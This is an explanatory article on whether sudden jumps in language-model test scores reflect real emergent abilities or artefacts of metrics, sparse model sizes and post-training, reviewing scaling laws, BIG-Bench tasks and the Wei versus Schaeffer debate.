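# How metrics and fine-tuning affect the apparent emergence of abilities in language models

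## What is measured when language models are scaled up

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token after another. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by increasing their scale, which means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computing operations, or FLOPs. Many measures of performance improve steadily with scale, but some test scores stay near the level of guessing across a range of model sizes and then climb steeply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts an often-cited case in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

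In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Researchers have since disagreed about what causes these jumps in performance. They could come from changes in the models, from the way answers are scored, or from the further training that most models get after they have learned to predict text.

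### The stages of training

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow because its developer, the nonprofit institute Ai2, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished model. It comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Training starts with pre-training, in which the network processes a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token better. Pre-training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens. A probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists two further stages before the base model is complete, "midtraining" and an extension to longer documents. A base model is designed only to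 continue text. Given a question, it may well produce a second question, since questions often come in lists.

Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same next-token loss but uses prompts paired with good responses as the training text, so the model learns to respond to a prompt by answering it. Instruction tuning is SFT in which the prompts are instructions.

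The next stage trains the model on preferences between answers. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

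Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes last. It replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a check that the final number in a maths answer is right. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, describes a loop in which one process has the model write many attempts and another uses their rewards to update the parameters. The model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt earns the same reward, so Olmo 3's developers removed prompts that the model already solved too often.

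Before RLVR, no stage rewards a final answer for being correct. Pre-training and SFT reward likely tokens, and preference training rewards answers that someone would choose. Ai2 also released a version that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these checkpoints to trace how a model changes from stage to stage, which is impossible when a developer releases only the final model.

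### Scaling laws and what they average over

Pre-training loss is the quantity that behaves best as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when data is plentiful, loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Similar laws hold for data and compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. These are small gains for a lot of money. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the influence of the result down to something else, namely that the laws hold over many orders of magnitude and so let developers estimate an expensive run from cheap ones.

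Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a fuller formula, with $D$ for the number of training tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no model can eliminate, because text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by a finite amount of training. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending extra compute mostly on larger models. The new fit implied that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and the team tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same compute. Scale therefore has more than one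 dimension, and a plot of test scores against parameter count can look different from a plot of the same scores against compute or loss.

The laws are also less exact than their reputation suggests. A replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that the published fit does not describe the reconstructed data adequately. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) refitted the formula on low-compute runs and used it to predict the losses of runs with up to fifty times more compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

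Even a law that predicted loss perfectly would not predict performance on individual tasks, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.00005 nats, too little to notice on a plot. Kaplan and colleagues made this point themselves by comparing loss to economic growth, whose smooth aggregate curve doesn't show which technologies produced it.

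Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this into a theory. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, "quanta", which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful pieces first, and the $k$-th piece is relevant to a share of the text proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Each piece lowers the loss, wherever it applies, from $b$ to $a$. After $n$ pieces the average loss is then approximately

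$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $\zeta$ (the Riemann zeta function) only supplies a constant. This is a smooth power law, although every step in it is a jump.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests whether abrupt learning can produce a smooth average loss, using an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether a particular set of three bits in a string adds up to an odd or an even number, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, at its own scale, while their average loss fell smoothly. The paper also examines real text, using the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia, a family of open language models. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions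 draw on many quanta, its term for the discrete skills a model learns, but that also makes the gradual curves weak evidence for the theory. The work establishes that a smooth average is compatible with abrupt improvement on the individual parts, though it is equally compatible with gradual improvement.

### From answers to scores

Testing a model for a particular ability requires a prompt and a scoring rule. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only the question or instruction. In few-shot prompting, it first gets a few solved examples and has to continue the pattern. Neither method changes the model's parameters. The examples matter most for base models, which have not been trained to answer questions and can infer the expected format from the examples.

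Suppose a smaller and a larger model, which both treat each digit as one token, are asked for 4217 + 3568, which is 7785. Both assign a probability of 0.9 to each of the correct first, second and fourth digits. The third digit depends on carrying a one. The smaller model assigns 0.4 to the correct digit, 8, and 0.5 to 7, which results from forgetting the carry. The larger model assigns 0.6 to 8 and 0.3 to 7. If each model always outputs its most probable digit, the smaller one answers 7775 and the larger one 7785.

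| Metric | What it records | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the whole output equals the target, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Edit distance | Digits to insert, delete or change to reach the target | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (options 7785 and 7775) | 1 if the correct option gets the highest probability, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score (same options) | Squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option; lower is better | 0.31 | 0.11 |
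| Log-probability of the target | Sum of the logarithms of the correct digits' probabilities | −1.23 | −0.83 |
| pass@10 | Probability that at least one of ten sampled answers is correct | 0.97 | above 0.99 |

The two models differ only by a moderate shift of probability on one digit. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy go from total failure to total success, while the Brier score and the log-probability improve moderately. For the Brier score, the two options' probabilities are first rescaled to add up to one, which gives the correct option 0.44 and then 0.67. For pass@10, the model samples digits at random according to its probabilities instead of always writing the most likely one. Each attempt by the smaller model then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.29. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.71 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so the smaller model already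 has about a 97% chance of getting the sum right at least once.

Edit distance changes in whole steps on a single written answer, as exact match does, but it gives partial credit. Over many questions, a model that gets three digits out of four right scores much better than one that gets none right, whereas both score zero under exact match.

Two features of the test also affect how a score looks. One is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on a question with four options and practically zero when the model has to write a four-digit number. The other is resolution, the smallest difference in scores that the test can show, which is roughly one divided by the number of questions. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

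### Sharpness and unpredictability

In their definition of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues inferred from an ability's absence in small models that it could not be predicted. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* distinguished sharpness from unpredictability. The emergence of an ability is sharp if the score goes from bad to good within a narrow range of scale, and unpredictable if nobody could have said beforehand where that range would lie.

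Seeing whether an ability improves sharply or gradually with scale requires testing models that are close in size. In the addition example, the model that scored 80% was thirteen times the size of the one that scored 8%, so the scores are consistent with either a sudden jump or a steady rise between those sizes.

Unpredictability also depends on the forecaster and what they measured. Someone tracking the log-probability on the sum above would have seen progress that exact match did not show. Wei and colleagues found that cross-entropy on several emergent tasks was already improving while the headline score stayed flat, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise.

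A sudden change can still be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, a network limited by its data learns a piece of knowledge once it has seen some threshold number of relevant examples, so a piece that is half as common needs twice as much data. Someone who knew how common each piece was could use the point at which the network learned the common ones to estimate when it would learn the rarer ones, though it would still learn each one suddenly.

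Performance can also change smoothly and still be hard to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to tasks on which scores get worse as models grow, and to others on which they get worse and then recover, forming a U-shaped curve. Even if that curve is gentle throughout, a forecaster who has results only from small models, where scores are falling, will wrongly predict that they keep falling. Such irregularities are not rare. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

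The sharpness of a jump in ability and its unpredictability raise different concerns and require different evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues note that emergence alarms safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous capability without warning. This concern is about unpredictability, since people have time to prepare for a sharp rise they expect. Replotting old results with a smoother metric can show that a jump was not sharp, but to show that it was predictable, someone has to forecast the large model's score before seeing it.

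### What complexity science means by emergence

Krakauer and colleagues object to how the word "emergence" is used for language models. They argue that in physics and biology, a system has emergent properties when it reorganises so that a new, simpler description can predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. Engineers, for example, can describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. An abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. No one would call it emergence when a computer program that did nothing useful works perfectly once a programmer adds the last loop.

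On this view, evidence of emergence has to come from inside the network rather than from test scores, especially when every parameter has been adjusted to fit a vast amount of human text. They give OthelloGPT as a possible case. This small model was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it appeared to form an internal picture of the board without any increase in scale. They are unsure even about this case, because the picture may be a large collection of rules of thumb and the evidence that the model uses it to choose moves is weak.

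Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the other side, arguing that neural networks do show genuine emergence of the kind found in other complex systems, because their abilities arise from the interaction of many simple units and cannot be derived from the behaviour of any single unit. That may be true, but it would make nearly everything a network does emergent, including abilities that improve smoothly, so it can't explain why some scores jump and others don't. The debate over test scores has used the looser meaning of emergence, and the stricter criterion has seen little use so far. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt the stricter criterion in their survey and report that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it.

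## The view that some abilities appear abruptly and unpredictably

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can forecast a large language model's loss precisely and still not know what the model will be able to do. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day. Developers can therefore use scaling laws to justify paying for a larger model, but not to predict which abilities it will have.

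One of their examples was the leap to 80% on three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. The remaining example, Google's program-writing models, is weaker because the score roughly doubled when the size did, from 6% of problems solved at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

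### Eight tasks and the scales at which scores left chance

A few months later, Wei and colleagues collected many more cases. They counted a few-shot ability as emergent if a plot showed models scoring at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. They called this a phase transition, after the sudden changes of state in physics. Their main evidence came from eight tasks. The table gives the smallest model in a family that scored above chance on each task. For the second, third and fourth tasks, that entry comes from *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list that Jason Wei, the paper's first author, published afterwards.

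| Task | What the model has to do | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified arithmetic | Add and subtract three-digit numbers, multiply two-digit ones | GPT-3 13B; LaMDA 68B | $2 \times 10^{22}$; $10^{23}$ |
| Phonetic transliteration | Convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) | GPT-3 175B | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Word unscrambling | Recover a word from its scrambled letters | LaMDA 137B | $6 \times 10^{23}$ |
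| Persian questions | Answer questions in Persian | PaLM 62B | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions truthfully | Gopher 280B | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Grounded mappings | Learn what a word such as a compass direction means in a grid described in text | GPT-3 175B | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 175B; Chinchilla 70B; Gopher 280B | $3$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
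| Word in Context | Decide whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM 540B | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

On seven of the eight tasks, models began to do better than chance within a fairly narrow range of training compute, between $2 \times 10^{22}$ and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOPs or less did no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it might mean that answering knowledge questions across many fields requires a minimum scale.

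However, a model can score above chance, which is the point the table marks, and still be far from reliable. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right only half the time and every harder kind of arithmetic right less than 10% of the time. Even the full GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right. It was probably calculating rather than recalling answers, though. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one.

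Wei and colleagues extended the idea from tasks to techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show intermediate reasoning steps, beat ordinary prompting only above roughly $10^{23}$ FLOPs, and instruction tuning helped only large models in the first experiments. But a related technique, fine-tuning LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions, helped models with as few as 40 million parameters. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends heavily on how people train and prompt the model, so Wei and colleagues did not claim that any particular scale is necessary.

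### Word in Context

Word in Context, the case that took the most compute, is the most instructive. Guessing gives 50%, and GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set with 32 solved examples in its prompt. OpenAI's researchers tried several phrasings of the question, but none helped. They suspected that the difficulty came from GPT-3's left-to-right design, in which the processing of each token draws only on earlier tokens. A bidirectional model can use the text on both sides of a word, which they thought might make comparing two passages easier. GPT-3 was also weak at judging whether one sentence implies another, which fitted this explanation. The researchers suggested building a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size.

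Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, failed too, at about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same left-to-right design, with eight times GPT-3's compute, and it scored above chance with a single example in the prompt. Wei and colleagues drew a lesson about negative results from this, because experts had attributed the failure to a plausible structural cause and it disappeared in a larger model of the same general kind.

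It is less clear that scale alone did this. PaLM also differed from GPT-3 in its training data and details of its architecture, and these differences mattered on other tasks. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM used slightly less compute than GPT-3 but beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 did not. Comparing PaLM's own versions is fairer, because the models with 62 and 540 billion parameters both trained on 780 billion tokens. Performance jumped from the smaller model to the larger, so reading from left to right did not prevent a model from doing the task. It may still have been a handicap, since BERT-Large, a much smaller bidirectional model, had already reached 69.6% after fine-tuning on the task, whereas doing it from a prompt needed PaLM's scale.

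The jump also looks less sudden with more examples in the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model nearly as large as PaLM that scored 51% with one example and 58% with several. GPT-3 scored 49% and 55%, although the 55% came from the development set and the test set score was lower. Scores with one example therefore stayed near chance until PaLM, while scores with several may already have been rising slowly.

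### BIG-Bench's breakthrough tasks

Four of the eight tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Its creators measured how steadily performance on each task improved with scale ("linearity") and how suddenly it improved ("breakthroughness"). According to Berti and colleagues, BIG-Bench's creators also observed that the sudden leaps disappeared under smoother metrics that gave partial credit.

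Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Wei's list includes 67 emergent tasks, 25 of which first emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 with PaLM. In *Intuitions on Language Models*, Wei (2024) reported that 29% of tasks improve smoothly. On dozens of others, no model beat chance.

The researchers could not tell from a task's subject which group it would fall into. A high proportion of tasks involving analogies and word meanings were emergent, but a low proportion of arithmetic tasks were, even though the best-known early example of emergence came from arithmetic. Performance improved smoothly on "simple arithmetic", jumped on "modified arithmetic" and stayed at chance on "multistep arithmetic". This suggests that performance on each task simply rises once models are good enough for its difficulty, and that the available models happened to fall at different points in that rise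 for the three tasks.

Sorting the tasks also required judgement. Wei and colleagues set no numerical limit for "near-random" and relied on two authors agreeing about each plot. BIG-Bench's creators gave a task about chemical elements as an example of breakthrough behaviour, but Wei and colleagues classified it as improving smoothly. One of the emergent tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about three percentage points.

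*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots scores on 12 steadily improving tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks against perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rather than model size. Scores on the breakthrough tasks climbed steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1 nats. At the same point, the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters began to separate the correct options from the incorrect ones. The steepness is expected because the six tasks were chosen for their sharp rises, but it is more informative that the rises lined up with how well the model predicts text.

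### What Wei and colleagues found about metrics

Before Schaeffer and colleagues made metrics central to the debate, Wei and colleagues had checked whether strict metrics were hiding gradual progress. They examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped. On all six, the loss on correct answers improved while headline scores stayed flat.

That concession is substantial but limited. On the three tasks where the model writes its own answer, the loss also began to improve faster at the scale where the score jumped, which produced an "elbow" in the loss curve.

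On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Suppose a model puts 99% on one of two options and chooses the right one only half the time. Its average loss on the correct answer is 2.31 nats. A model that always gives both options 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. Its loss on the wrong answer is lower by the same amount. The steady improvement in loss on these tasks therefore came partly from less extreme probabilities. Accuracy rose when the probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged.

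Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for words that overlap with the target. The jumps remained. This is good evidence that exact match did not cause the jumps on tasks with long answers, but it is poor evidence for arithmetic, where the answer is a single number and counting overlapping words gives hardly any partial credit. Wei and colleagues left out word unscrambling for much the same reason.

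### Wei's replies to critics

The following year, after critics had begun to call emergence a mirage, Wei replied to several objections in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. One objection was that jumps depend on strict metrics. Wei answered that strict metrics are often the ones that matter, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. He added that any scheme for giving partial credit would be arbitrary. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Edit distance counts this as one small error, although the answer is off by 7,000.

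This argument is right about usefulness, since a developer deciding whether to sell a calculator should look at exact match. But the usefulness of exact match doesn't settle whether the model itself changed abruptly or whether the change could have been predicted. The log-probability of the correct answer also avoids the arbitrariness that Wei objects to. Wei accepted that a smooth metric would be very significant if it let people predict exact-match scores, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

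Wei also argued that some jumps survive a change of metric. His main example was phonetic transliteration, where LaMDA's cross-entropy loss has a large kink that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted. Scale may not be the only cause of this kink. According to the paper's table of models, the LaMDA versions with 1 to 29 billion parameters trained on 132 to 142 billion tokens, the next version, with 69 billion parameters, trained on 292 billion, and the largest trained on 674 billion. The training data therefore more than doubled at the point where the scores rose sharply. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, loss depends separately on parameters and data, so the increase in data could bend the curve by itself.

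*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) offers better support. Wu and Lo pooled 56 models and rescored three of the disputed kinds of task with a version of the Brier score. The curve for the Persian questions became smooth, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. So Wei's general claim, that smoothness on some tasks doesn't imply smoothness on all, holds up better than his chosen example.

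#### Logarithmic axes and missing sizes

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) notes that emergence plots typically show training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies the compute. Critics also argued that the curves would look smooth on an ordinary axis. Wei replotted the arithmetic task on an ordinary axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He added that developers scale models by multiplication, and that PaLM grew about eightfold from one version to the next.

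The critics are partly right about three-digit addition. If GPT-3's score grew in proportion to its size and reached 80% at 175 billion parameters, it would be about 6% at 13 billion and 3% at 6 billion. The measured scores were 8% and about 1%. When model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, this roughly proportional growth looks like a long flat stretch followed by a leap. The largest model's score would still have been hard to forecast, because someone who assumed proportional growth from the 1% at 6 billion parameters would have predicted 29%.

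The gaps between model sizes matter at least as much as the axis. There was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and no Gopher model in these comparisons between 7 and 280 billion. Critics said that with enough intermediate sizes, the improvement would surely look continuous. Wei granted that this was reasonable in theory, but replied that scores would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that nobody could find the turning point by extending the flat part. He wrote that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, whereas some abilities are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

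Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. This undermines the idea that all models share one critical size, but it is weak evidence about any single family of models. If each family jumps at a different size, the average over thousands of models will still rise gradually. The averaged curves were also wavy, and on the harder benchmarks gains became unpredictable above about 84 billion parameters, which fits Wei's argument about forecasting.

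#### Curves that fall before they rise

Wei's most persuasive examples are tasks with U-shaped curves, where performance falls and then rises as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, had identified eleven such tasks using models of up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested these tasks on PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest version of PaLM used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with scale on four tasks, rose throughout on one, and followed a U-shape on six.

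They suggested that such tasks contain a "distractor task" alongside the real one. Small models can do neither, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the distractor task, which leads them to wrong answers, and large models learn to ignore it. They did not test this idea, but Wu and Lo found a question in MMLU that illustrates it. The question asks where, by the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". Small models gave 18% on average to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", the lowest of the four. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if "doesn't" were missing.

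Even after recovering, the largest PaLM scored about the same as the smallest or worse on several of the U-shaped tasks. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, performance became flat or U-shaped on all four tasks where it had kept falling as models grew. With worked reasoning in the example, models of every size got a logic task called Modus Tollens almost entirely right. A fall and recovery can therefore reflect how models interpret a question as much as what they can do.

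Wei doubted that any change of metric or plot would make such curves look smooth or predictable. Wu and Lo partly answered him. They sorted the questions in each benchmark by difficulty and found that scores on hard questions followed a U-shape, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and then kept rising. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the total looked flat. The total rose sharply when scores on the easy questions began to rise again. By fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the jump, they forecast the jump better than the usual method of fitting one S-shaped curve to the total. But they made this forecast in hindsight, since they located each threshold from the complete data and chose the flexibility of their curves to suit the shapes they had observed. Their work shows that the small models' results contained signs of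 the jump, but not that someone would have recognised those signs in time.

### The examples today

Current leading models pass nearly all of the original tests, so three-digit sums and scrambled words no longer distinguish between them. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking whose six benchmarks included a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, closed in March 2025 after evaluating 4,576 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its creators considered it obsolete because the benchmarks did not assess the reasoning and agentic abilities in which models were improving.

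Later models' success on tasks that no model could do in 2022 partly supports Wei and colleagues, who had called those tasks prime candidates for future emergence. Predicting continued failure from the flat performance curves would have been wrong. But scale doesn't explain all of this success, because developers also improved the training data, added new kinds of post-training and let models reason at length before answering. A high score today also doesn't show whether performance rose suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still introduces emergent abilities with the 2022 definition and then describes their suddenness as contested.

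## The view that the jumps come from the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the same jumps can appear without any sudden change inside the models. A model's chance of getting each token right could rise steadily with scale while a score computed from whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. The jump would then come from the researcher's choice of scoring rule. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Although its title uses the word "mirage", Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the abilities reported so far appear to be products of the analysis.

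### How a smooth loss gives a sudden score

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in its number of parameters $N$, with positive constants $c$ and $a$:

$$\text{loss}(N) = (N/c)^{-a}$$

There is no term for loss that no model can eliminate, which is reasonable for a sum, since a sum has only one right answer. Since this loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, it gives the chance $p$ that the model produces the correct token, which climbs gradually towards 1:

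$$p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)} = \exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{-a}\right)$$

Now suppose that the answer has $L$ tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, whatever happens on the others. Exact match requires all $L$ to be right, so its expected value is about

$$p^L = \exp\!\left(-L\,(N/c)^{-a}\right)$$

Edit distance mostly counts wrong tokens, so its expected value is about $L(1-p)$. For an answer of five tokens:

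| Chance $p$ of getting each token right | Exact match, $p^5$ | Expected edit distance, $5(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average and adds 14 percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes one more and adds 42 points. The exact-match curve has no break, but it looks like a jump because it stays near zero for so long and because researchers usually have few models on the steep part. Schaeffer and colleagues list this shortage of models as a separate cause.

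With longer answers, the rise in accuracy occurs at larger model sizes. For a ten-token answer to be as likely to be entirely right as a five-token answer, the loss per token must be half as large. If $a$ is 0.5, halving the loss takes four times as many parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration. Their argument requires only that the loss fall smoothly, which they expect partly because scaling laws have held for many kinds of network. That is weaker support than it seems. For $p$ to rise from 0.5 to 0.97, the loss on the answer has to fall from 0.69 to 0.03, a factor of 23. At the rate that Kaplan and colleagues measured for ordinary text, this would take almost $10^{18}$ times as many parameters. GPT-3's arithmetic improved far faster than that, so the loss on sums must follow a different, steeper curve, and only measurements on sums can show whether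 that curve is smooth.

### Small test sets and scores of exactly zero

The model in the top row of the table gets 0.24% of its answers right, so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On a plot, it would then look no better than a model that writes random digits, which has $p = 0.1$ and gets one answer in 100,000 right. But it averages one fewer wrong digit per answer (3.5 against 4.5), and 100 questions are plenty to detect that difference. Exact match would need a much bigger test to separate the two models. With 10,000 questions, the better model should get about 24 right and the random one probably none.

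Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, got the same benefit without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, with a limit of around 100,000 attempts, and divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and success rates rose steadily with size. Their tasks included Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emoji. Wei and colleagues had listed this task as emergent only with PaLM.

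Lucky guesses matter when success rates are this low, so Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It". Their method also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds so often that it can hide small models' progress.

Hu and colleagues accept the argument about resolution but reject the change of metric because, they argue, a smooth substitute can't explain why exact match itself rises suddenly. This is a little unfair, since $p^L$ explains the sudden rise, and they derive the same formula for their own success rates.

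### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the best-known example, arithmetic by GPT-3 models. They used the four models in the GPT-3 family that were publicly available from OpenAI in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI may have fine-tuned these models. The team had them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

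They scored the same outputs in two ways. For answers of four or five digits, exact match showed the familiar jump, while edit distance improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that every model, even the smallest, did better than chance under exact match. Finally, they compared answers of different lengths. As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

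Scoring the same outputs with two metrics is a clean design, because any difference between the curves has to come from the metric. It is harder to tell which curve better reflects the models' ability. Suppose that models of every size get four digits of a five-digit answer right, and that above some scale they abruptly start getting the last one right too. Exact match then jumps from 0% to 100%, while edit distance falls from 1 to 0 on a scale that runs up to 5, which could look like gradual improvement. An average over digits can hide a real jump, just as the average loss over all text can. The largest model was also 26 times the size of the next largest, so the smooth curves give little evidence about what happens in between.

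The result on length is the best evidence of the three. If one hard digit decided everything, longer answers would not become geometrically harder.

The two metrics also diverge on current models. *StepBench* (2026) tests whether models can put the shuffled steps of a procedure back in order. For GPT-5.6-sol, exact-order accuracy was 86.8% with two steps and 33.1% with nine or more, while a score based on edit distance fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. Compounding can account for a drop as large as the one in exact-order accuracy, because a model with an 86.8% chance of ordering each neighbouring pair correctly would get all eight pairs in a nine-step procedure right 32% of the time. Some of the drop may not reflect real mistakes, though, because exact-order accuracy counts harmless swaps as failures.

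### The BIG-Bench cases

Outsiders had no access to most of the other models with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed the published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if abilities really emerged, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. BIG-Bench had 39 preferred metrics, and an automatic measure of suddenness found possible emergence under at most five. In Wei's hand-labelled list, jumps appeared under only four metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92% of the cases.

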